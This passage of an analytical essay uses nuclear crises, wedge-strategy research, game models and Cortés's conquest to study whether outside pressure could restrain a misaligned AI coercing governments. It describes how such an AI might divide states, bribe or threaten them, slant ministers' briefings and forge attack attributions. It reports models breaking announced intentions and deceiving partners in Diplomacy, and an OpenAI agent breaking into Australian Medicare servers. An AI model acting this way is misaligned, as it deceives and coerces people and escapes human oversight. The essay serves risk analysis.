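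The Eisenhower administration knew that world opinion opposed the use of nuclear weapons, and resented it. Tannenwald (2009), in *The Korean War*, quotes Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saying in October 1953 that "we must manage to remove the taboo". In the roundtable by Trager and colleagues, Tannenwald argues that norms against nuclear use largely explain why nuclear compellence fails.

The 1958 crisis better shows how strong the taboo was. A memorandum that Dulles discussed with Eisenhower that September predicted revulsion in most of the world, especially Japan, if the United States used nuclear weapons. It added that the revulsion might not last if the strikes were small and brief, and that losing Taiwan could be worse. Dulles had taken R into account and seemed willing to accept it. Eisenhower wanted any fighting to start with conventional weapons, but this only delayed the decision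 about nuclear weapons.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned on 7 September that he would treat an attack on China as an attack on the Soviet Union. China had offered to resume talks with the United States the day before, so the worst danger may already have passed. Chinese leaders later complained that the Soviet Union had offered support only when it was safe to do so.

Allies can also push a threatener to go further. In *Absolute Alliances*, Rapp-Hooper (2015) argues that a state with a vague promise to protect a weaker ally tends to get drawn into that ally's crises to show that the promise is real. The American and Soviet roles in 1958 are two of her cases. In 1955 Washington had tried to persuade the Nationalists to give up the islands, but three years later it was risking war over them. An AI might have no allies, and it would then face neither this pressure nor objections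 like Britain's.

### Suez

The clearest case of restraint is the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt. Britain and France then demanded that both sides pull back from the canal and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy it. Egypt refused, so they bombed its airfields and landed troops on 5 and 6 November.

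Eisenhower had advised against using force, but the British went ahead, believing he would tolerate it. Instead, the United States backed a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations and refused to help Britain borrow from the International Monetary Fund while currency traders were selling the pound heavily. Britain lost $279 million of its reserves in November. It agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, when its troops were only part of the way down the canal, and received the loan in December after promising to withdraw.

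The Soviet Union had also threatened Britain on 5 November, when its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked the British what position they would be in if a stronger country attacked them with rockets. The timing alone cannot show which pressure worked, but Soviet missiles posed little immediate danger to London, and Eisenhower had made it clear that he would defend his allies if the Soviet Union attacked them, while the run on the pound was already happening. France, which had arranged its own loan before the invasion, wanted to continue but could not manage without Britain. It was easier for Britain to stop because Israel and Egypt had accepted a ceasefire, which removed the official reason for the landings, and because the operation had divided British opinion. But without the financial pressure, Britain would probably have gone on for at least a few more days and taken the canal.

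Sechser and Fuhrmann count Suez among the few successes of a nuclear-armed threatener, though they treat it as a borderline case of nuclear compellence (Ohnishi tabulates their cases). Bulganin seems to have got what he demanded mainly because his targets' own ally was demanding it too, which affects how we should read the statistics on nuclear threats.

### The Soviet soundings of 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. To get China to negotiate over the border, the Soviet Union combined offers of talks with hints of nuclear attack. That summer its officials began asking foreign communist parties and the United States how they would react if it struck China's nuclear facilities. Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman, a State Department official, over lunch on 18 August. Stearman replied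 that the United States would be concerned but would certainly want to keep out of a major conflict. If Moscow was trying to estimate R, his reply was encouraging.

*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) documents the argument that followed. The State Department thought that Davydov was merely curious. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed that the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly, and worried that they were trying to suggest that Washington secretly approved. William Hyland, a member of his staff, wrote that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster for the US", since it might deal with China's nuclear weapons. The government settled on neutrality. In late September Nixon approved Kissinger's proposal to have American diplomats deplore a pre-emptive strike, but it is unclear whether the instruction went out.

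A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had told the Soviet ambassador in 1969 of an American order to prepare nuclear strikes on more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. The South China Morning Post reported the story as Nixon saving China. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, finds no support for it in the available archives. Nixon did put American nuclear forces on a secret alert in October 1969, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* lists deterring a Soviet attack on China among the possible explanations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote afterwards that he could not judge whether the alert had succeeded because he did not know its purpose.

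The Soviet Union might well have held back anyway. Gerson finds no evidence that it ever seriously considered a nuclear strike, though it may have considered a conventional one more seriously. Its leaders feared a long war against an enormous Chinese army. That fear came from the target's own strength, so it belongs in K and is little evidence about the effect of third parties.

The United States may have helped the threat to work. On 27 August the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking other communist governments about an attack on China. China ordered preparations for war the same day and agreed to talks some weeks later. Gerson argues that Chinese leaders took the threat seriously because the Americans evidently did. Publicity can expose a threatener to criticism, but it can also make the threat more credible. An AI with no history of carrying out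 threats could gain a great deal of credibility if a government sounded alarmed.

### China, India and Russia since 2022

In September 2022 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, publicly told President Putin that this was not an era of war. At the same summit, Putin acknowledged that China had "questions and concerns" about Ukraine. In November President Xi called on other countries to oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Putin had said a few days earlier that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

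Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. China and India were well placed to influence Russia because they had become the main buyers of its oil. Russia knew they could stop buying it, even though they never did.

Russia may also have held back for other reasons. The United States had privately warned it of catastrophic consequences. American intelligence had feared that Russia's southern lines would collapse, but they never did, because its troops withdrew from the city of Kherson in fairly good order. We don't know what Putin would have done if they had been routed, or whether he ever came close to a decision.

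The restraint also seems to have been narrow. In March 2023 Putin and Xi signed a statement saying that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad. Four days later Putin announced that he would station some in Belarus. Fear of losing China's support may have helped prevent a nuclear attack, but Russia kept making nuclear threats.

### Whose displeasure could cost an AI anything?

The argument that outsiders could not restrain a misaligned AI assumes that it has no alliance to keep, no trade or international standing to lose, and no public to answer to. It would not share Acheson's worry about frightening allies, and nobody could pressure it as Eisenhower pressured Britain. If all this is true, R is zero and the AI will act whenever B is greater than K. Its threats would also be easier to believe. Ohnishi describes the "madman theory", on which a nuclear threat is more credible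 if the leader making it seems not to care about the consequences. An AI with nothing to lose would not have to fake this indifference, as leaders do.

An AI would have no treaty allies, but Britain's influence came from its airfields and the help it was expected to give in a war, and an AI could need help too. A government might shelter it, and other AI systems might share computing power with it or choose not to report it. Any of them could put pressure on the AI by ending that help. Other AI systems might not restrain it, though, since those with similar goals might take its side, and its own copies would hardly be third parties.

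The premise about trade is the weakest, because an AI has to get its electricity, chips and repairs from someone. It may also need a reputation for sparing governments that comply, or the next government will have less reason to comply.

An AI has no voters, but this matters less than one might think, because voters do not always restrain leaders. Dingman suggests that Truman sent nuclear-capable bombers to the Pacific in July 1950 partly to blunt Republican attacks on him. The Soviet leaders of 1969 were cautious even though they faced no elections.

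So R depends on what others can take away from the AI if it acts. We can write this as

R = (p₁ − p₀) × L × (1 − s)

Here L is what the AI would lose if outsiders cut off its supplies. The chance that they do so is p₁ if it carries out its threat and p₀ if it holds back, and s is the share of the loss that it could replace from elsewhere.

Suppose B = 15, K = 10, L = 40, p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.1, and the AI can replace nothing. R is then 0.5 × 40 = 20. The AI would gain 15 and lose K + R = 30, so it holds back. If it finds other sources for half of what it needs, R falls to 10 and it still holds back. Once it can replace more than three-quarters, R drops below 5 and it acts. These numbers are invented, but they show how the AI's behaviour could stay the same while its dependence falls, and then change suddenly. Governments that watched only its behaviour would have no warning.

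Under the formula, dependence alone does not restrain the AI. If governments intend to cut it off whatever it does, p₀ equals p₁ and R is zero, so it has no reason to hold back even if it needs them for everything. Eisenhower could restrain Britain because he was willing to release the money once it withdrew. Few governments would want to promise a misaligned AI that it could keep running if it behaved, and the AI might not believe them. If governments can shut it down safely, they should, and the problem disappears. Restraint matters when they can hurt the AI but cannot be sure of removing it.

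### An AI acting through a government

A misaligned AI with great influence over the ministers of a country with close allies might persuade them to threaten a neighbour. The allies could object, stop lending and withdraw their troops. If the ministers still make the decisions, this pressure could work as well as it did at Suez, because they have an alliance, an economy and a public to think about.

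However, an AI that can move to computers elsewhere has little reason to advise restraint, even if sanctions would ruin the country. It might also prepare ministers' briefings and make an ally's warning sound milder than it was. A visit like Attlee's would then have an advantage over a telegram, because the AI could not edit a private conversation. The allies would also want to establish who actually controlled the weapons, as they did after Truman's remark about the commander in the field. They could shift pressure from the government to the AI by offering to help ministers remove it.

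Allies' pressure on ministers offers less protection as the ministers lose the ability to overrule the AI. If officials and machines will follow the AI's orders without the ministers' approval, the allies are pressing people who no longer make the decisions.

### As dependence on people falls

The opposite extreme is an AI with its own power stations, chip factories and repair robots. The table lists the steps between an AI that rents everything and one that does not depend on anyone else.

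| What the AI still needs from people | Who could restrain it by withdrawing help | How soon it would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computers in one country | The operator, the power company or the government there | Minutes to hours |
| Rented computers in many countries | Several governments or companies acting together | Hours to weeks |
| Power and repairs for computers it controls | Power companies, technicians and makers of spare parts | Hours for power, months for repairs |
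| New chips only | Chip makers and governments that control exports | Years |
| Nothing | Nobody | Never |

Third-party pressure has to work quickly because a crisis may be short. American pressure worked at Suez because Britain was losing reserves faster than its troops could take the canal. Refusing to sell new chips would do little to an AI whose deadline was a week away, unless it cared a lot about what it could do years later. Suppliers would also have to be willing to act, and some would have reasons not to.

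Objections and sanctions would achieve nothing against the self-sufficient AI. A rival's warning might still work if the rival could find and destroy the AI's power stations, or if another AI system could match the AI. The target might be able to do the same, which would raise K. The AI would also have less to demand, since it would not need anyone's computers or electricity. But it might still want governments to leave it alone, and could value that enough to make B very large.

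No AI system is known to be close to this point. Making advanced chips takes specialised machines and materials from many countries, and thousands of skilled people. But outsiders could lose most of their leverage over an AI before it could do all of that itself. With a large stock of chips, its own power supply and machines that could do repairs, it could outlast almost any embargo. Companies may well bring this closer by replacing human staff with AI for commercial reasons, long before any AI has threatened anyone.

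## Dividing states with separate offers and threats

If an AI can move its work to any country that will still host it, no single government can cut it off. Several would have to act together, so the AI has a reason to deal with each of them separately. It could offer one government money or protection, threaten another, and tell a third that the first two had already agreed. It could also make one government look responsible for an attack on another.

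### Wedge strategies

A wedge strategy is an attempt to prevent, weaken or break up a coalition of opponents. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford argues that the wedge strategies most likely to have large effects use selective accommodation. The divider gives some potential opponents concessions, compensation or other inducements to stay out of the way, but doesn't need them to change sides.

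In August 1939, Britain and France were trying to bring the Soviet Union into an alliance against Germany. To prevent that, Germany offered Stalin a non-aggression pact and, in a secret protocol, a share of eastern Europe. Stalin accepted, and nine days later Germany invaded Poland without having to fight the Soviet Union.

A divider can also threaten to harm a state if it stands by its partners. Russia's nuclear warnings to the United States over Ukraine were partly an attempt to do this. But threats risk pushing the members of a coalition closer together. Drawing on alliance diplomacy around both world wars, Crawford (2022) argues in *The Power to Divide* that dividers do best when they credibly accommodate their enemies' allies or likely allies. Izumikawa replies that coercion has worked better in many historical cases than this suggests. In his account, states usually prefer to divide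 their opponents with rewards, but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat.

Recent cases suggest that rewards divide allies more effectively than threats, though attempts to divide them often fail. CNA (2022), an American research organisation, studied six attempts by China and Russia to divide the United States from its partners and found one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to cause trouble between Turkey and the rest of NATO. Heavy-handed pressure sometimes backfired, as when China's pressure on Australia pushed Australia closer to the United States. Six cases are few, and the comparison may make rewards look more effective than they are. CNA found that China and Russia tended to use coercion after rewards had failed, so they may have used it mostly on the hardest targets.

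An AI that expected governments to shut it down would have the motive for coercion that Izumikawa describes. But it might also be able to reward governments with unusually little effort, for example by repairing a country's vulnerable software or doing medical research for it. It could also negotiate with fifty governments at once. Germany rewarded Stalin with other countries' land, and an AI could offer one government secrets it had stolen from another.

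### How an offer to one party harms the rest

In 1991 Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley described this mechanism in a market. A monopolist asks its customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from any newcomer. A newcomer needs a certain number of customers to cover its costs, so if enough customers sign, no newcomer enters and every customer keeps paying the monopoly price, including those who refused. A customer who expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, so a tiny discount can be enough to get a signature, even though the contracts together leave all the customers much worse off.

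This version depends on customers expecting the worst of each other. If they could agree to refuse, the scheme would fail. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that the monopolist can often avoid this problem by offering customers different terms or approaching them one after another. It then needs to pay only some of them properly, even though all of them are harmed.

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) point out that people use the maxim loosely for several related mechanisms. They sort these mechanisms using two standard games. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the others settles for a hare. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, each player could gain at once by betraying the other and holds back only because betrayal would damage future cooperation. A divider can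 exploit the hunters' doubts or the prisoners' temptation. Governments may also leave resistance to each other without any offer from an AI, but in the cases discussed here the AI actively makes that problem worse.

### A game with three states

Suppose an AI makes the same demand of three states, and its coercion succeeds if at least two accept. If it succeeds, every state loses 10, perhaps because the AI gets enough computing power to be beyond anyone's control. The AI then rewards each state that accepted with 1 and punishes any state that refused with a further loss of 4. If only one state accepts, the coercion fails, the AI gives that state nothing, and the other two penalise it by 2. These numbers are made up to show the structure of the problem.

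| States that accept | Result for each acceptor | Result for each refuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 0 |
| Two | −9 | −14 |
| Three | −9 | – |

An outcome is stable if no state could do better by changing its own answer while the others kept theirs. It is stable for all three to refuse, because each gets 0 and would get −2 by switching. It is also stable for all three to accept, because each gets −9 and would get −14 by switching, although every state would be 9 better off if they all refused. Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other, so an AI that could persuade each government that the others were about to give in would not have to pay for anything in advance.

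The outcome with two acceptors is not stable, because either could end the coercion by changing its mind and would then have 0 instead of −9.

Now suppose the AI pays one state, A, 3 for accepting, whatever the others do. If the other two, B and C, refuse, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 by accepting, which is better than the 0 it would get by refusing. Joint refusal by B and C is still stable, because each has 0, and if either switched, the AI would have its second acceptor and the switcher would end up with −9.

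But a single acceptance among them is now enough for the coercion to succeed. Before the purchase, B could have kept refusing without loss even if C accepted, because one acceptor was too few. After the purchase, if C accepts, B gets −14 by refusing and −9 by accepting, so it accepts too.

Before the purchase, if B thinks A and C are equally likely to accept and will decide independently, it refuses as long as it puts each one's chance of accepting below about 79%. After the purchase, B has to consider only C, but it refuses only if it puts C's chance of accepting below 64%.

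If the others also give in, A has made a poor bargain, because its total after a successful coercion, including the advance payment, is −10 + 1 + 3 = −6. If r is the chance that A's acceptance leads another state to accept, A expects 1 × (1 − r) − 6 × r, or 1 − 7r, and it takes the money only if r is below one in seven. The state easiest to buy may therefore be the one that most trusts its partners to refuse, because it thinks it can take a small payment without doing real damage.

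The AI can do still better by making its offers in sequence. Suppose each answer is public and binding, and everyone knows the AI is able and willing to spend slightly more than 20. If A refuses, the AI can buy B and C for a little over 10 each, which covers their loss, and A will be left with −14. A expects this, so it accepts the ordinary payment of 1 and gets −9. B knows that if it refuses, the AI will buy C, so it accepts too, and C follows. The AI spends only 3 in total, because its known willingness to spend the 20 is enough to make refusal look pointless.

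The states can change the payoffs too. If they raised the penalty for a lone acceptor from 2 to 4, a payment of 3 would leave A with −1, and it would refuse. They could also set up a fund that paid 6 to any state that held out alone. A lone refuser would then have −8, which is better than −9, so universal acceptance would no longer be stable. The states would have to commit to both measures before the AI started making offers, and keep the fund out of the AI's reach.

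### The conquest of Mexico

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) uses this and two other conquests to argue that a small force can quickly defeat much larger powers without an overwhelming advantage. He credits better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish had learned from earlier conquests. An AI might therefore not need godlike weapons to take over. He imagines humans with AI advisers fighting other humans, and the advisers somehow ending up in charge.

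By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors for the final assault of the conquest in May 1521, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies who help win the next.

Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy of four provinces that the Aztecs had failed to conquer. It fought him at first, then joined him in September 1519. Kokotajlo's summary mistakenly describes Tlaxcala as a city that was considering rebellion and places the alliance after the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520.

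The historian Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, thinks Tlaxcala was winning that fight. It had killed nearly a fifth of the Spaniards and wounded almost all the rest, and they were running low on food and weapons. But Tlaxcala's own losses were heavy, Hassig considers its position against the Aztecs ultimately hopeless, and its rulers could see how useful Spanish guns and horsemen would be for breaking up enemy formations. Its two strongest provinces were also competing for power. The general Xicotencatl the Younger, whose family ruled one of them, wanted to keep fighting, while Maxixcatl, who ruled the other, wanted an alliance. When the council ordered a halt, Xicotencatl refused to stop until Maxixcatl's troops and those of a neighbouring ally had left the field.

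The historians' main correction is that Tlaxcala was also using Cortés. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. Soon after the alliance began, Cortés massacred the nobles of Cholula, a city that had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. According to Spanish accounts, he had discovered an ambush. Hassig finds this implausible and suggests that the Tlaxcaltecs wanted the attack, partly as a test. The attack removed a nearby enemy and made it much harder for Cortés to change sides.

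Cortés therefore didn't have to create the divisions he exploited. In the three-state game, a state that refuses is assumed to keep something worth having, set at 0. Tlaxcala was already under severe pressure from the Aztecs, so refusing Cortés would have left it with much less than that. If a rivalry already leaves a state at −9, and it believes the AI's victory would end the rivalry, then a result of −9 is no worse than what it has. The AI could get that state's help by offering almost nothing in return. The governments most open to such an offer might be those that fear a neighbour more than they fear the AI.

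After the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan, having lost more than 865 of their own men and about 1,000 Tlaxcaltecs, Cortés badly needed help. Tlaxcala stayed in the alliance but used his need to demand control of three other cities. By the following spring, Cortés depended less on Tlaxcala. He had a strong new ally in the city of Texcoco, and Tlaxcaltec workers had already cut the timber for the ships he needed on the lake. He could now risk killing a Tlaxcaltec leader, and he had Xicotencatl hanged, supposedly for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge and thinks the motive was political.

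The allies also misjudged what a Spanish victory would mean. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that Mesoamerican conquerors usually demanded tribute and left local rulers and religion alone, so the allies had reason to expect something similar from Spain. Spain, however, was beginning to impose direct control. Tlaxcala did secure partial autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, but it had thought it was joining a familiar kind of war. A government that made a deal with an AI would know even less about what the AI would do after winning.

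Readers objected to Kokotajlo's comparison that smallpox explained much of Cortés's success. He added a caveat about times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three histories. Smallpox killed Maxixcatl as well as the new Aztec ruler, so it didn't only help Cortés, but it is hard to know how the war would have gone without it. Because this was a war of conquest, it is better evidence about splitting opponents than about making threats.

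The Spaniards were divided too. Cortés was defying his superiors and had to defeat a force they sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to turn the invaders against each other, and suspects the invaders were united in the ways that mattered. If several AI systems with different goals backed a demand, governments could at least try to turn them against each other.

### Would governments believe an AI's promises?

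A government might turn down even a generous offer because it expects the AI to come back for more. Research on coercion between states supports this worry. In a 2010 article, *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argued that very powerful states can fail to coerce others because their targets expect a concession to invite further demands. In 2024, Reid Pauly described an assurance dilemma, in which making a threat more believable can also make the target doubt that it will be spared if it complies.

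In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein gives reasons to expect this problem to be especially bad with AI. He uses a standard model in which two sides divide resources worth 1 and can fight over them, though fighting destroys some. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20%, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to each, so the AI would do better to accept a deal that gave it 0.45. If its chance of winning later rises to 80%, fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to it, which is more than the deal gives it, so it has reason to reopen the deal. Humans who see this coming have little reason to trust the AI to keep to the original terms.

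Goldstein expects such shifts in power because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because when power changes gradually, the two sides can renegotiate along the way.

Some bargains would themselves cause the shift in power. Letting an AI improve itself, even within limits, would make it stronger, while an off-switch would make it weaker. Compromise is difficult because any concession changes who would win the next dispute. An AI's demands on governments would often have this effect. For example, a state that handed over computing power would strengthen the AI threatening it.

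There may also be no obvious place to stop. Schelling observed that states use conspicuous lines that both sides recognise, such as a coast or the first use of nuclear weapons, to help keep wars limited. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no territory, cities or civilians of its own, so many of these lines would apply to only one side. A promise to take only one data centre would also be hard to believe, because no such line separates the first data centre from the second.

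All this makes states less likely to accept, but the three-state game shows when they still would. Suppose governments expect the AI to cheat by never paying the promised 1 and by making later demands that raise each state's loss from 10 to 25 if the AI succeeds. This distrust makes the coalition a good deal stronger. A state offered 3 in advance now accepts only if it puts the chance of another defection below 1 in 23, rather than 1 in 7. Once the AI has bought A, B holds out unless it thinks C is more than 86% likely to give in, up from 64%.

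However, it doesn't help a state that expects the other two to accept. That state will face the AI's later demands either way, and it loses 25 by accepting and 29 by refusing, so it still accepts. Distrust gives every government a reason to want the coercion to fail, but once the coercion seems bound to succeed, no single government gains by refusing. The exception is when the AI is so untrustworthy that it would inflict the extra 4 on states that accept too. A state then loses 29 either way, so the threat gives it no reason to accept.

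An AI could also work around distrust. It could pay in advance, as it paid A, or divide a bargain into small steps and do its part of each before asking for the next. It could do something that damaged its relations with the government's rivals, as the massacre at Cholula may have done for Cortés. It could ask only for neutrality, which would add less to its power than computers would. A government would more readily agree not to join an embargo, even if the embargo was the only thing that could have stopped the AI.

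Governments do make deals with parties they don't trust. Stalin had little reason to believe Hitler in 1939, but he made a pact with him anyway. He gained territory and some time, and thought this better than the alliance Britain and France were offering. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. An AI whose power was growing fast could put governments in a similar position. Some might want to attack it before it got stronger, while others might settle early, when they could still get something in return. A wedge strategy would need governments to disagree in this way. Goldstein's model doesn't cover that case, because it has only two sides, AI and humanity.

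### How AI systems have bargained

Researchers can test some of this by having AI systems play out crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

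The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini about half the time. Claude's pattern is the most relevant to promises. At low levels of escalation, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than announced in 70% of cases at middle levels and 60% at high levels. Its opponents had the record of its earlier moves but did not adjust.

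A model could also escalate after long restraint. In one game GPT-5.2 held back for most of 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before the deadline. The simulation sometimes made moves more extreme at random to represent accidents, and it turned this one into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. A government that tested an AI with small promises might learn very little about how it would behave when more was at stake.

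When a model made a move at the nuclear level, which could be a threat or an actual attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory thing any of them did was return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. If AI systems really were this unwilling to give anything up, they would be bad at selective accommodation, the kind of wedge that Crawford thinks works best, because it requires conceding something to somebody.

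These games are limited evidence for that. Payne had the models play leaders of hostile superpowers in a contest with a winner and a loser, and their developers have since released stronger models. The opponents were also AI systems, so we can infer little from the 25% about how human governments would respond. Two-player games also can't test a coalition. Some scenarios involved the credibility of an alliance, but the allies existed only in the background story, so nobody could offer them anything and they could not defect.

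The board game Diplomacy comes closer. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiating in private and then moving at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022 Meta entered an AI system called Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, but a 2024 review of AI deception by Peter Park, Goldstein and others describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England. Cicero then promised to protect England, and told Germany once England believed this.

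In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against each other. In one game Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition against it. o3 won over Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, although Claude could have seen from the contest's rules that such a draw was not allowed. o3 later betrayed Claude and won the game.

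These are a few striking games, and Diplomacy rewards betrayal because its players start as rivals. Governments facing an AI would share an interest in refusing it and could punish a defector for years. On the other hand, Cicero and o3 started with no more power than any other player and could not threaten all the others at once.

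## When states cannot tell who is threatening them

Governments can unite against an attacker only if they agree on who it is. A state that blames its neighbour for a blackout will prepare against that neighbour, and the neighbour will probably do the same. If an AI caused the blackout, it has divided two states that could have cut off its computers together, without offering either of them anything.

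Attribution means working out who carried out an attack or stands behind a threat. It was seldom a problem in the nuclear cases, because leaders such as Khrushchev made their threats in their own names. Cyberattacks are harder to attribute, since the attacker can work through other people's computers in several countries and leave misleading traces.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of four exercises about this problem, which the American research organisation RAND began in spring 2025. RAND has also run exercises on other AI crises. In each two-hour exercise, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

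Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories. The agents have no known motive and do not communicate.

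In all four runs, the players argued over who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, because their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including mobilisation to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. A terrorist attack might call for a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They thought the responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible, because the United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation.

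The players also looked for steps that would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

A real government might not stop there. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive measures. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Even an American president who was fairly sure that an AI was responsible might therefore send ships to the western Pacific as a precaution, and Beijing would see the ships without knowing why they had been sent.

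Players in every run wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI. One group added that such an AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need some other way to talk.

Four runs are not enough to establish how officials usually behave, and RAND made small changes to the scenario along the way. All the roles were American, so the exercises cannot show whether Chinese leaders, who might have suspected the United States of attacking them, would have agreed to cooperate. The script also identified the attacker correctly after a week, and the players had no reason to doubt it. Because the AI never demanded anything, the exercises cover only part of the problem of coercion, namely how an unexplained attack could divide states.

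### Acting on a suspicion

A government may prepare against a rival it thinks is probably innocent, because trusting a guilty rival could be the worse mistake. The table gives invented losses for a government that has been attacked.

| What the government does | Loss if the rival did it | Loss if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares against the rival | 30 | 70 |
| Cooperates with the rival | 90 | 20 |
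| Takes only defensive steps and waits | 45 | 45 |

Let p be the chance that the rival did it. Preparing against the rival has an average loss of 70 − 40p, and cooperating has an average loss of 20 + 70p. The two are equal when p is about 45%. If those were the only choices, a government that saw a 48% chance that the rival did it would prepare against the rival, even though it thought an AI was the more likely culprit.

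The loss from waiting is 45 whoever is guilty, so waiting is the best choice when p is between about 36% and 62%. The defensive steps that RAND's players listed are most useful in this range, because they make it less dangerous to wait for better evidence. But waiting does more harm if an AI is spreading in the meantime. If the loss from waiting when an AI is guilty rises from 45 to 65, waiting is never the best choice, and the government has to act on its suspicion.

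The rival faces the same problem. It sees another state preparing against it, and if it prepares too, it looks guiltier than before.

### A false trail at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Wi-Fi failed, the official website went down, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians had most systems working again by the next morning.

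The attackers had planted traces in their software that pointed to North Korea. Blaming the North would have been badly timed, because its athletes marched with South Korea's that evening while Kim Jong Un's sister watched from the stands.

About two weeks later, American officials told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In March the security company Kaspersky published evidence that the attackers had forged the trace that pointed most convincingly to North Korea. The United States did not charge Russian officers until October 2020, 32 months after the attack. Britain publicly blamed Russia on the same day and said the hackers had posed as both Chinese and North Korean.

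So intelligence agencies may identify an attacker in weeks and still take years to make a public case. An ally might accept a private assurance in the meantime, but a neutral state or a rival has less reason to. Investigators of the Olympic attack could also compare it with earlier Russian operations, and Russia had an obvious grievance, because a doping scandal had kept its athletes from competing under its flag. If a misaligned AI attacked for the first time, investigators might have no earlier operations to compare.

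### OpenAI's model in Australian government systems

In *US v China*, Alpert recalls that on the second day of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The intrusion had happened three months earlier, on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents the government released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

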